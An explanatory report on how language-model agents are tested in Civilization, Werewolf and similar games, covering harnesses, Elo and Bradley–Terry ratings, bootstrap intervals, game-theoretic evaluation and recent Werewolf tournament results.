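# Evaluating language-model agents in Civilization, Werewolf and other complex games

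## The two games and how a language model plays them

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes text in reply; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. An LLM agent is a model placed in a loop in which it reads a situation, chooses an action and receives the result. Games are convenient for studying these agents, and much of the work uses two of them, Civilization and Werewolf. Civilization is a computer game about building an empire, and a single game can last more than 300 turns. Werewolf is a party game in which players have secret roles, and it ends after a few rounds of talking and voting.

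Both games depend on hidden information, meaning facts that decide the game but that some players cannot see. In Civilization, these include unexplored land and rivals' armies and plans. In Werewolf, they are the other players' roles. Chess has no hidden information, since both players see the whole board.

### Civilization

Researchers have worked with Civilization V (2010), Civilization VI (2016) and Freeciv, an open-source relative. The details differ, but in all three each player leads a people from a small ancient settlement towards world power. On a turn, a player moves scouts, settlers and soldiers, decides what each city builds, picks the next technology to research, and trades, allies or goes to war with rivals. The map in Civilization VI has roughly 4,000 six-sided tiles. At first, a player sees only the few around the first settlers, and "fog of war" covers the rest.

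Civilization VI has six ways to win. A player can conquer the rivals (Domination), research far enough to complete a series of space projects (Science), draw tourists with art and monuments (Culture), convert the other civilizations (Religion), earn points in a world congress (Diplomacy), or hold the highest score when the turns run out (Score). A player who watches only one of these routes can lose to a rival who is pursuing another.

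Civilization is hard partly because the game is long and early choices can limit later ones. Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *CivBench*, a benchmark for Civilization VI, that some choices, such as where to found a city, are irreversible and constrain everything after them. They warn agents that an empire with three cities on turn 100 will struggle to catch one with five. But founding a city uses production that could have gone into soldiers the empire may need to survive on turn 60. *SAGA* (2026) describes the problem as dividing one pool of resources among six competing domains (technology, government, diplomacy, city development, expansion and the military), with no feedback except a final score that arrives very late.

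The score during play is a poor guide to a player's later standing, because an investment lowers the score now and raises it many turns later. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026), a study of training agents for Freeciv, examined pairs of positions from eight strategy games and found that this problem affected between 8% and 68% of the pairs.

### Werewolf

In Werewolf, a small group of players who know who is on their side plays against a larger group who don't. Games like this, in which players with secret roles talk and vote to find or protect a hidden minority, are called social deduction games. The version of Werewolf most relevant here has eight players.

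| Role | Players | Side | What the player does at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 2 | Werewolves | Chooses a victim together with the other Werewolf |
| Seer | 1 | Village | Picks one player and learns that player's role |
| Doctor | 1 | Village | Picks one player to protect from the Werewolves |
| Villager | 4 | Village | Nothing |

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where language models play chess, poker and Werewolf against each other. In its version of Werewolf, play begins at night. The Doctor chooses whom to protect, the Seer investigates a player, and then the two Werewolves vote on a victim, with the second seeing how the first voted. If they disagree, or if they pick the player the Doctor is protecting, nobody dies.

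In the morning a moderator (here a program) announces the death and reveals the dead player's role. The survivors speak in turn, for at most two rounds, and then vote one after another. Whoever gets the most votes leaves the game, and the moderator reveals their role too. If the vote is tied, nobody leaves. The cycle of night and day repeats until the players have voted out both Werewolves or the Werewolves equal the other players in number.

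The village starts with six players against two Werewolves and can lose after two mistaken votes. If the Doctor saves nobody, the first night leaves five against two, and a mistaken vote leaves four against two. A second night and a second mistaken vote leave two against two, at which point the Werewolves win.

So the outcome depends heavily on what players say. *Werewolf Arena* (2024), an earlier test with the same eight roles, included a simple simulation without language models. The village won 1.2% of 100,000 games when players could share no information, and always won when the Seer announced every Werewolf it found and everyone believed the announcement. Real games fall in between because a Seer who speaks up becomes the obvious victim for the next night, and a Werewolf can also claim to be the Seer.

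### How a model plays through text

A language model plays both games through a harness, software that turns the state of the game into text, reads the model's answer, passes it to the game and handles errors. The harness may also give the model a memory or tools.

Andrews and colleagues give an annotated example of one turn in Civilization VI, turn 87 of 330, with the agent leading Scythia. The agent requests an overview, and the harness returns a few lines giving 156 gold in the treasury, 24.3 points of science per turn, and second place with a score of 198 to Babylon's 245. The agent then requests a list of its units and finds a barbarian warrior three tiles from an unescorted settler. The model reasons that a horse archer can shoot the warrior from a distance without taking damage, and it sends an attack order with the target's coordinates. The game computes the result, and the harness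 reports 47 points of damage, which leaves the warrior with 53 of 100 hit points. After handling its other units and its cities, the agent ends the turn with a short diary entry. The plan is to kill the warrior on turn 88 and found a city on turn 89. A whole game takes thousands of such requests and orders.

Some harnesses give the model less control. In *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated benchmark of the same name for Civilization V, the model sets the strategy by choosing which victory to aim for, what to research, and how much weight to put on defence or gold. The game's own AI then moves the units, so a win doesn't show that the model can control them.

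In Werewolf, the *Game Arena* harness builds each prompt from the rules, the player's role, the state of the game, a log of everything the player has seen and thought so far, and the current task, such as casting a vote. The model returns private reasoning, which no other player sees, and a public action, which can be a speech, a vote or a choice of target.

In one *Werewolf Arena* debate between agents running on 2024 models, Ginger, the Seer, announces that Derek is a Werewolf. The village splits, and some players suspect Ginger instead. Derek falsely claims another role and makes an accusation of his own. This turns one wavering Villager against him, but the Doctor keeps suspecting Ginger and switches to Derek only after another player, Tyler, backs her up. The researchers tracked these shifts by polling the players after every speech, in trial votes that did not count and that the players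 did not remember. In a harness with a private field, the record of Derek's turn would also include his reasoning, in which he knows he is a Werewolf, next to the speech in which he denies it.

Models also make mistakes that no human player would, such as answering in the wrong format or making moves that the rules forbid. The penalty depends on the harness. *Game Arena* gives a chess player three more attempts, without explaining what was wrong with the move, and counts the game as lost if all three fail. A Werewolf player whose answers stay unreadable only forfeits the turn.

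### What a game can test

Playing these games well takes at least three abilities, and they are worth keeping apart.

Civilization tests planning over many turns more than any other ability. An agent has to pursue a goal for hundreds of turns, commit resources to it early, and drop it when the situation changes.

Werewolf depends more than Civilization does on theory of mind, psychologists' term for working out what someone else knows, believes or wants. The Doctor who wonders about Ginger has to consider what a real Seer would say at this point and what a Werewolf posing as the Seer would say. Derek has to guess which lie the others will accept. Civilization players need some theory of mind too, since rivals make and break deals, but they can play much of a game without it.

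Playing these games also requires following instructions, which is easy to overlook because it looks like part of playing well. *Game Arena* tells Werewolf players to put the team's victory above their own survival, since a Villager may need to sacrifice himself to expose a Werewolf. Its chess prompt tells the model to play its strongest move, because a model might otherwise reasonably assume that the user wants a friendly game. Andrews and colleagues advised their agents to check every 20 turns how close each civilization was to winning. An agent can understand why that check matters and still not do it, and the final score doesn't show whether an agent failed to understand the advice or failed to follow it.

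### Why researchers turned to games

Game-playing programs are much older than LLM agents, and until recently each was made for a single game. *Terra Nova* (2025) traces the Civilization line back to Amato and Shani, whose 2010 program learned to switch among four ready-made styles of play in Civilization IV, and to Branavan and colleagues, whose 2011 program for Civilization II used the text of the game's manual. The best-known system to combine language with strategy is Cicero (2022), which could play only Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move their armies all at once. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues trained Cicero on 125,261 games between people and coupled its language model to a separate planning engine (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). Over 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the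 top 10% of those who had played more than once. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a harness that lets general-purpose models as small as 24 billion parameters play the game without special training.

By then the usual tests for language models were becoming less useful. Most are fixed sets of questions. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues point out that the best models get close to full marks on these tests, which then no longer separate them, and that the questions leak into the text used to train new models, so a high mark may reflect memory. Having people or other models judge free-form answers avoids a fixed list of questions, but judges apply uneven standards and tend to favour long answers. A game gets harder as models improve, because the opponents improve too, and its rules determine who won.

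This is a good argument, though it is weaker on memory than on the other points. Andrews and colleagues accept that models may have trained on the many online guides to Civilization, but they argue that every game still produces a new situation. Chess suggests that memory helps early in a game and less later. *Game Arena* tested models that were current in February 2026, and two of them, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, often needed more than ten retries to finish one game. In games with many retries, only about 10–20% of the retries came early, probably in part because the models had memorized the standard openings.

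Opponents who improve also bring a complication. A result in a game is always a result against somebody, and the set of players a model faced is its opponent pool. Duffy and colleagues had each model play France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, so a high score there means skill at beating Devstral-Small. Chen and colleagues say plainly that their ratings hold only relative to the pool. (The next section explains how such ratings work.)

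In self-play, copies of one model fill every seat. The term also has an older meaning, training a program by having it play against itself, which is how Bakhtin and colleagues use it. Tests of LLM agents usually involve no training. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues put Gemini 3 Pro Preview in all eight Werewolf seats for 500 games under each of several sets of rules, to see which rules favoured the village. Self-play works for comparing rules, but it cannot show how a model ranks against others, because the same model wins and loses every game.

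Andrews and colleagues spent between $31 and $229 in model fees and two to eight hours on each game of Civilization VI. Their results come from 23 games, compared with 31,472 for the Werewolf results in *Game Arena*.

More seriously, a win may not show which ability produced it. Cicero became famous for negotiating, but Duffy and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues which found that it succeeded mainly through better strategy, and much less through its messages to other players. Duffy and colleagues' own experiments raise the same doubt. When they rewrote the instructions to encourage attacking, the same model, Devstral-Small playing France, went from three wins in ten games to nine. Ten games is a small sample, but a jump that large is hard to attribute to luck. A comparison between two models can therefore partly be a comparison between two prompts.

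Negotiating can make a model less likely to win. In the same study, when players could negotiate, OpenAI's o3 led Moonshot's Kimi-K2 by only 0.65 points on the study's game score, a difference well within chance. Without negotiation, the lead grew to 3.1 points. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with its neighbours had made it less likely to take their land.

In Werewolf, too, how long a player survives is an unreliable measure of skill, and how often they vote for a real Werewolf is an unreliable measure of deduction. *Beyond Survival* (2025) warns that survival and win rates are coarse measures and can mislead. A Seer who dies after exposing a Werewolf may have played the best move available. The *Game Arena* data show a similar problem with votes. One common measure of voting success was close to its maximum for every model, good or bad. Players settle on a target during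 the discussion and then vote with the group, partly to avoid giving themselves away, so the vote reflects agreement more than private deduction.

One response is to change one part of the set-up at a time. *lmgame-Bench*, a set of six popular games, has a harness with perception, memory and reasoning modules that researchers can switch on and off to see how much of a score depends on each. This works well for separating the model's contribution from the harness's. Separating the model's abilities from one another is harder, and for that researchers have had to examine what the agents checked, said and did during the games.

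## How wins are turned into ratings

A tournament produces a list of who played whom and who won. The simplest summary is each model's win rate, but a model that wins 60% of its games against weak opponents may be worse than one that wins 50% against strong ones. Ratings correct for the strength of opponents, but they rely on assumptions that suit chess better than team games with secret roles.

### Elo ratings and the Bradley–Terry model

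Arpad Elo devised the best-known rating scale for chess players. On an Elo scale only the gap between two ratings has a meaning. If A's rating is d points above B's, A's expected win rate against B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two players with equal ratings should each win 50% of their games. A player rated 100 points higher than the opponent should win 64%, and one rated 200 points higher should win 76%. For a gap of 430 points, 10^(−430/400) is about 0.084, so the higher-rated player should win 1/1.084 of the games, or about 92%. Draws count as half a win.

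To get ratings from results, researchers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). Each player has a positive strength s, and

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A player three times as strong as its opponent wins three games in four. A computer adjusts the strengths to make the actual results as probable as possible. Multiplying the base-10 logarithm of each strength by 400 converts it to the Elo scale, and the two formulas then agree. A 430-point gap is a strength ratio of about 12 to 1, which again gives the stronger player a 12/13, or 92%, chance of winning.

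The fit can also compare players who have never met. If A beats B in 80% of games and B beats C in 80%, then A, B and C have strengths of 16, 4 and 1, and A should beat C in 16 games out of 17. Very large gaps deserve some suspicion, however. In the chess results of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, which cover models current in February 2026, DeepSeek V3.2 has a rating of 0 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview has 1325. Taken literally, this means DeepSeek would win about one game in 2,000. The two played only 40 games, far too few to measure a gap that large directly, and the figure comes largely from games involving the models rated between them.

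Elo's own procedure updates a player's rating after each game by adding K × (result − expected result), where K is 16 or 32. If K is 32, a player with a 430-point lead gains 2.5 points for a win and loses 29.5 for a defeat. Updating after every game suits people, whose strength changes over the years. But it makes the final ratings depend on the order of the games, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, and order should not matter for a language model that stays the same throughout a test. The Bradley–Terry fit uses all the games at once, so their order does not affect the ratings.

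If a model wins every game, its strength has no best estimate, because a higher value always fits the results slightly better. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) includes a common remedy, a small penalty on extreme strengths. An unbeaten model's rating therefore depends partly on the size of the penalty.

### How many games it takes

Researchers usually use the bootstrap to show how uncertain a rating is. A program takes a record of, say, 500 games and draws 500 at random with replacement, so some games appear several times and others not at all. It recomputes the ratings from this sample, then repeats both steps 1,000 times. The range containing the middle 95% of an agent's recomputed ratings is its 95% bootstrap confidence interval.

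In the chess tournament, the interval for Gemini 3 Pro Preview is 1217 to 1428, and the interval for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, rated 28 points lower, is 1205 to 1405. These results do not settle which of the two is better. DeepSeek's interval is 0 to 0 because all ratings are measured relative to DeepSeek's, so the uncertainty about DeepSeek is included in the other intervals.

A bootstrap resamples only the games that were played, so if a model won all ten of its games, every resample contains ten wins and the interval for its win rate has no width. Results that depend on each other also have to be resampled together. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues resampled their poker results in whole episodes of 100 hands, because the models could see the earlier hands of an episode and adapt to them. A Werewolf game with six villagers and two Werewolves can yield twelve pairwise results, one for each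 villager-Werewolf pair, but the game's single outcome decides all twelve. Resampling them separately would make the intervals much too narrow.

For a plain win rate there is a simple formula. If the true win rate is p, then 95% of the time the observed rate over n games falls within about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

of it. Ten games at a 50% win rate give a margin of 31 percentage points either way. In Elo terms, a player who wins five games out of ten could be 250 points better than the opponent or 250 points worse. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* reports a Werewolf tournament with ten matches for each pair of seven models. Each model played 60 matches in all, for a margin of about 13 points, so the overall ranking is firmer than any single pairing but still rough.

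Small differences in skill take many more games to detect. Suppose one player wins 55% of the time against an opponent, a lead of 35 Elo points. By convention, a test should report a difference no more than 5% of the time if the players are even (5% significance), and should detect the difference 80% of the time if the 55% is real (80% power). Meeting both standards takes about 780 games. Over that many games, an even player's win rate nearly always falls within 3.5 percentage points of 50%, so the researcher concludes that a player is stronger only if it wins more than 53.5% of them. A true 55% player does so about four times in five.

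Playing 780 games is affordable for chess or Werewolf. Andrews and colleagues spent $31 to $229 on each game of Civilization VI, so 780 games would cost about $24,000 to $179,000. Their 23 games would give a margin of error of 20 percentage points, even if a single model had played them all. Rating players on their estimated standing during play is one way to learn more from each expensive game, and a later section covers this for Civilization V.

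### Cycles and the choice of opponents

The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a single strength, whoever the opponent is. It can't represent cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Differences in playing style can cause cycles. For example, a Werewolf that lies boldly might fool trusting players but fail against suspicious ones, who have weaknesses of their own.

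In an invented example with three players, A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70% and C beats A in 70%. Each wins half of its games overall, so all three get the same rating, and the ratings wrongly predict 50% for every pairing. If an exact copy of B joins the tournament, A gains an opponent that it usually beats, and C gains one that it usually loses to. A new fit then puts A about 70 points above C and predicts that A will win 60% of their games, although C still wins 70% of them.

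Copies don't cause this harm when the players fit on a single scale. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives the condition for this, which is that for any three players A, B and C, the odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A multiply to 1. The product is 4 × 4 × 1/16 = 1 in the earlier example with strengths 16, 4 and 1, but about 12.7 in the cycle.

Balduzzi and colleagues also found a real cycle among three Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second version beat a program called Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

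A cycle in the results may also be due to chance. When three players are equally good, each is equally likely to come out ahead in any pairing, and two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found an average of about two cycles in samples of 1,000 of their Werewolf games, and none in the full set of 31,472.

Even without true cycles, ratings can go wrong when the opponent pool changes, as it does whenever companies release or retire models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They found that the site had withdrawn 205 of 243 public models without announcing it, and they argue that such removals can violate the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model and make the rankings unreliable. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues expect a similar problem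 for game ratings, since old and new models may share few or no opponents.

### Roles and teammates

A Werewolf player's chances of winning depend heavily on their role, and players may not get an even mix of roles the way chess players can by taking turns with the white pieces. In one set of self-play games, under rules that a later section examines, the village won 73.4% of the time and the Werewolves 26.6%. If two equally good players each play ten games under those rules, one who is a Werewolf five times can expect 5 × 0.266 + 5 × 0.734 = 5.0 wins, while one who is a Werewolf twice can expect 2 × 0.266 + 8 × 0.734 = 6.4. A researcher who treated those win rates as a measure of skill would rate the second player about 100 Elo points higher. With two Werewolves chosen at random from eight players, about one player in 13 gets the role five or more times in ten games.

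Balanced schedules or many games remove this luck, but they don't settle how much each role should count. In the eight-player game, four seats belong to Villagers and one to the Seer, so a raw win rate gives play as a Villager four times the weight of play as the Seer. Foaster calculates Elo ratings by role.

Team games also make it hard to credit individual players. When the village wins, all six of its players win, including one who voted wrongly every day. Assigning teams at random evens this out over time, because every player gets both good and bad teammates. But one player out of six may change the result only slightly, and small effects take many games to measure. If a player shifts its team's chance of winning by 2 percentage points, the 95% margin of error takes about 2,400 games to shrink to 2 points. Even then, a test would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it 80%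 of the time takes about 4,900 games.

Some rating systems model teams directly. *MINDGAMES* (2026), the report of a 2025 competition for LLM agents, uses TrueSkill, which stores an estimated skill and an uncertainty for each agent. It adjusts both after every match, and surprising results change them more. TrueSkill treats a team's strength as the sum of its members' skills, which describes a Seer poorly because the Seer's discoveries help little unless someone believes them. Agents in the competition also earned some credit by accident in Secret Mafia, a six-player relative of Werewolf, where a few agents made so many errors that the rankings partly rewarded players for outlasting them.

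Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried two ways to measure teamwork. They first rated pairs of models, counting a result only when both members of one pair won and both members of another lost. Even after 31,472 games, 48% of the entries in the table comparing the 28 possible pairs of eight models were zero, and the ranking was inconclusive. They then devised a "substitution index", which compares the win rates of groups of models that have filled a given role with the win rates of the same groups after one model replaces another. The published formula and its explanation disagree about the sign. In the formula as written, a positive value favours the original model. The index shows which replacements tend to go with more wins, but not what the better teammate did, and their report lists fair credit among teammates as an open question.

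### Game-theoretic evaluation

Game-theoretic evaluation (GTE) addresses how roles are weighted. Liu, Gemp and colleagues developed it for chatbots that answer users' prompts, in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). They were concerned that Elo ratings reflect average performance, so anyone can shift the ranking by adding many similar prompts. They compared 17 models from 2024 on 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which the top model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. Its Elo rank had dropped sharply by the time 250 copies were added, but GTE still ranked it first with 500. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged the answers and may have favoured its own, which casts doubt on its first place but not on the finding about copies.

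The method treats the evaluation itself as a game. For Werewolf, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues replaced the prompts with roles. The calculation has four steps.

1. For every model and role, divide the games the model won in that role by the games it played in it. Call the result v(model, role).
2. Set up an imaginary game with three players. Two of them, A and B, each pick a model, and the third picks a role. A receives v(A's model, role) − v(B's model, role), and B receives the same number with the opposite sign. The role chooser receives the size of the gap, whichever way it goes, and so looks for roles that separate the models.
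3. Find an equilibrium, a way of playing in which no player gains by changing only their own choice.
4. Rate each model by its average lead or deficit, in win rate, against the combinations of opposing model and role that occur in the equilibrium.

For the third step, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used a correlated equilibrium instead of the more familiar Nash equilibrium, in which players choose independently. They worried that a Nash equilibrium might settle on a single role and make the ratings too sensitive to noise in that role's results. A correlated equilibrium can be described using a referee who draws a combination of role, A's model and B's model from a known list of probabilities, and tells each player only their own part. The list is a correlated equilibrium if no player can do better, on average, by disobeying the referee. Many lists usually qualify, and the maximum-entropy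 one spreads the probability as evenly as possible.

Here is an invented case with two models and two roles.

| | Win rate as Werewolf | Win rate as Seer |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | 55% |
| Model Y | 30% | 65% |

X leads by 20 points as Werewolf, and Y leads by 10 as Seer. The maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium is:

| Role | A's model | B's model | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | X | X | 19.2% |
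| Werewolf | X | Y | 10.8% |
| Werewolf | Y | X | 10.8% |
| Werewolf | Y | Y | 6.1% |
| Seer | X | X | 19.2% |
| Seer | Y | Y | 33.9% |

The Seer role never comes up when the two models are different. If it did, the role chooser could switch to Werewolf and turn a 10-point gap into a 20-point one. When the referee tells A to pick Y, the role is Seer twice as often as Werewolf. Switching to X would then lose 10 points in two cases out of three and gain 20 in the third, so A gains nothing on average by disobeying. When the referee tells A to pick X, switching to Y would lose points on average.

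Y meets X in the Werewolf role 30.0% of the time and loses 20 points, and in the Seer role 19.2% of the time and gains 10. Y's rating is therefore −6.0 + 1.9, or −4.1 points. The same sum for X is zero, which is the highest possible GTE rating, though zero may be the lowest rating on an Elo scale. If a model could score above zero against the equilibrium, A would gain by always picking it, and the list would not be an equilibrium. Google DeepMind's *polarix*, the code library for these calculations, includes a note about the same ceiling.

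The Werewolf evaluation also corrects for noise, which the invented case leaves out. Before solving the game, the program replaces each gap in win rates with the probability that one model's rate is really higher than the other's. Noisy comparisons get probabilities closer to one half, so the role chooser has less reason to pick them. The correction matters most for rare roles. If eight models shared the Seer's seat equally over 31,472 games, each would hold it about 3,900 times, and its win rate in that role would have a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. The researchers get confidence intervals for the final ratings by bootstrapping the games and solving the whole problem again for each resample.

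### Whether the ratings are unbiased

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues call GTE "the definitive, unbiased measure of model skill", but its ratings still depend on which other models were playing, because they are all calculated from the table of win rates. GTE accounts for the luck of role assignment by comparing models within each role.

Suppose, in the invented case, that X's lead as Werewolf comes from a trick that works only on gullible villagers. Against a more careful pool, X and Y both win 30% of their games as Werewolf, and their results as Seer stay the same. The new equilibrium gives Y a rating of zero and X a rating of −3.3, so Y now ranks above X although neither model has changed. This reversal could not have been predicted from the calculation, because the table does not record who the opponents were.

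Liu and colleagues' original setting is less exposed to this problem. Their table compares two models' answers to the same prompt, and adding a third model doesn't change that comparison. In Werewolf, an added model plays as a teammate in some games and an opponent in others, which changes the win rates of every model it plays with. So even if a method ignores duplicate models in the finished table, its ratings can still be affected by how those duplicates changed the game results.

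The protection against copies within the table is also in doubt. Liu and colleagues showed that Shannon entropy, the usual measure, does not make ratings immune to copies in games like these, and they designed a replacement that counts identical options as one. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe their choice only as maximum entropy. If they mean Shannon entropy, copies can change their ratings. In the invented example, listing the Seer role twice changes Y's rating from −4.1 to −2.0, even though it adds no information.

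Full immunity to copies also has drawbacks. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) argues that evaluators can then no longer copy important tasks to give them more weight, and that equilibrium methods may judge agents on only a few tasks even when there is plenty of data. Someone choosing a model mainly for honest teamwork might reasonably want the Villager role to carry more weight than an equilibrium method gives it.

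The published Werewolf order may still be right. Elo ratings and two voting methods rank the models in the same order as GTE, so the ranking does not depend on which of these methods is used. But all four used the same games and would share any bias from the pool. GTE also produced narrower confidence intervals than the other rating systems, but this shows only that similar games would give similar ratings. A better test would be to split the public games by which models held the other seats and check whether the ratings stay the same.

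## Tournaments of Werewolf and similar games

Werewolf tournaments for language models grew from a few hundred games in 2025 to more than 31,000 in 2026. Some tournaments have one model play every member of a team, while others mix several models on each team, which changes what we can infer about a model from a win.

### Werewolf Arena and Foaster

In Werewolf Arena, which Google researchers published in 2024, every agent bid before each speech to show how much it wanted to talk, and the highest bidder spoke next. The test therefore covered when to speak as well as what to say. A Seer who has discovered something has a reason to bid high, while a Werewolf whom nobody suspects may do better by keeping quiet.

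Foaster, a French startup that builds AI agents, extended this design in 2025 with a six-player game. Two Werewolves face a Seer, a Witch and two ordinary villagers. The Witch has one potion that saves the night's victim and one that kills. Before the first night, the players elect a mayor, who breaks tied votes. Foaster added the election to give players speeches and votes to reason about on the first day, when they normally know almost nothing.

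In each game, one model played both Werewolves and another played the whole village. Each of the 21 pairs of models played ten games, five with each model as the Werewolves. OpenAI's GPT-5 won 58 of its 60 games (96.7%) and had a final Elo rating of 1492, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 63.3% and a rating of 1261, and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B came last with 15% and a rating of 980.

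GPT-5 won 58 of its 60 games, which is too many to be luck. If anything, its rating of 1492 understates its lead, because the gaps between that and the other six ratings imply a win rate of only about 87%. Ten games per pair show little about how the other six models rank. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5 mini finished within 15 points of each other, so their order could easily be due to chance.

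Foaster also draws conclusions from single pairings, such as one model's Werewolves against another model's village, and describes some of them as a "rock-paper-scissors" edge. Each pairing has five games, and two equal opponents would finish 4–1 or 5–0 about 37.5% of the time. If all 42 pairings were even, about 16 would still have one of these lopsided scores.

Foaster measured how often the village voted out one of its own members. Against GPT-5's Werewolves, this happened on 93% of both first and second days. The rate fell from 60% to 44% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 53% to 30% against Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Foaster takes GPT-5's steady rate as evidence that it can keep up a false story while the village learns more.

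The rules explain part of this result. If the village votes out a villager on the first day, at most two villagers are left by the second vote, and two surviving Werewolves then have at least half the votes. A model that keeps both Werewolves through the first day therefore has a much easier second day than one that has lost a Werewolf.

The game excerpts that Foaster published include both blunders and clever play. In one game, Kimi-K2 played a Werewolf named Hugo, who asked the village why the Werewolves had chosen Alice. Nobody had died that night, so only the Werewolves and the Witch could know that Alice had been the target. When Alice pointed this out, Hugo claimed to be the Witch who had saved her. In private, Hugo reasoned that the real Witch would not want to come forward and contradict him. The claim protected him for a while, but the real Witch then killed him with her second potion.

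### Game Arena's 31,472 games

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published a far larger test in September 2026. It covers eight models from four companies, and both teams in a game could contain several different models. The models are older than the report. Kelly (2026) announced the Werewolf leaderboard in February in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, and the same two models were already at the top in its results from January 22.

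| Model | GTE rating | 95% interval | Elo rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% | −0.01% to 0.21% | 151 | 144 to 160 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% | −0.67% to −0.05% | 124 | 116 to 132 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | −1.72% to −0.52% | 122 | 115 to 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | −1.98% to −0.64% | 110 | 103 to 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | −4.33% to −3.01% | 96 | 89 to 105 |
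| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% | −6.05% to −4.41% | 50 | 43 to 59 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | −6.17% to −4.39% | 39 | 33 to 48 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | −7.93% to −5.63% | 0 | 0 to 0 |

The GTE ratings use the game-theoretic method explained in the previous section, giving more weight to roles in which the models perform differently. These ratings should not exceed zero, so Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rating of 0.10% is probably due to a small inaccuracy in the calculation.

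Elo and two voting methods rank the models in the same order as GTE. Copeland's method, one of the two voting methods, gives a model a point for each rival it beats more often than not. The eight models have eight different scores, from 7 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 0 for GPT-5 mini, so every model had a winning record against every model ranked below it.

Some places in this order are more certain than others. The researchers resampled the games 1,000 times and reranked the models with Ranked Pairs, the second voting method. Within the 95% ranges, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was always first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fifth and GPT-5 mini last. GPT-5.2 ranged from second to fourth, and the two Grok models could trade places.

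The number of games also affects how many cycles appear. As noted in the previous section, samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, and the full data contained none. Resamples as large as the full data set contained an average of 0.047, or about one cycle in every 21 resamples. Most of the cycles in the small samples were therefore noise, so there is good reason to distrust a rock-paper-scissors pattern in a tournament of 210 games. But the head-to-head results combine all the roles, so they can't rule out a cycle in which one model's Werewolves do unusually well against another model's villagers.

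Only 151 Elo points separate first place from last. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 mini are on opposite teams, the better model should win about 70% of the time. The same two models are 800 points apart in chess, where each decides all of its side's moves. In Werewolf, each is one of eight players, and the other six also affect who wins.

In the ratings by role, both Gemini models contributed to wins in every role, and GPT-5 mini did badly in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning had negative results as the Seer. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that these two models struggled to share what they had learned without drawing suspicion. That is plausible, but a Seer can also fail by investigating the wrong players, by waiting too long to speak, or by speaking so early that the Werewolves kill it the next night. Someone would have to read the games to identify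 the cause, because win rates don't show why a Seer failed.

The analysis of teammates, which estimates the effect of replacing one model with another in a given role, gave similar results. Replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro Preview helped in every role. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 were also strong teammates, while the two Grok models and GPT-5 mini were weak ones. The value of the Claude models depended on the role and on which model they replaced.

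Google runs Game Arena, and Google's models came first. The rules of Werewolf determine the winner, so no judge could favour Gemini. But a harness can suit one model better than another, and the researchers tuned the rules using games between copies of Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They have published the prompts, code and full game records, so others can check whether this gave Gemini an advantage.

### Why survival, votes and speed say little

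Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also tried several simpler measures, but none distinguished the models well. For most models, players in key roles, such as the Seer and the Werewolves, survived about half the time. Dying early can be good play for a Seer, and also for a Werewolf, which may give itself up to make its partner look innocent.

Every model scored about 0.65 for identifying opponents correctly, and scores for successful voting were close to the maximum of 1. The players tended to vote with the group, so it is hard to tell from either score what each of them had worked out.

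The voting procedure probably makes this worse. Players in Game Arena vote one after another and can see the earlier votes, so the last voters often know the result before they choose. Secret, simultaneous votes would reveal more about what each player believed. The trial votes in Werewolf Arena came closer to this.

Speed and margin of victory hardly varied between models either, and the rules leave them little room to vary. If somebody dies every night and every vote removes a player, eight players become seven after the first night, six after the first vote, five after the second night and four after the second vote. The village has to remove two Werewolves, and the Werewolves win as soon as they equal the other players in number, so neither side can win before the second vote. The third vote always decides any game still going by then. Nearly every game without a rescue or a tie therefore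 lasts two or three days. The Werewolves' margin of victory is just as limited, because the game ends once they reach equal numbers.

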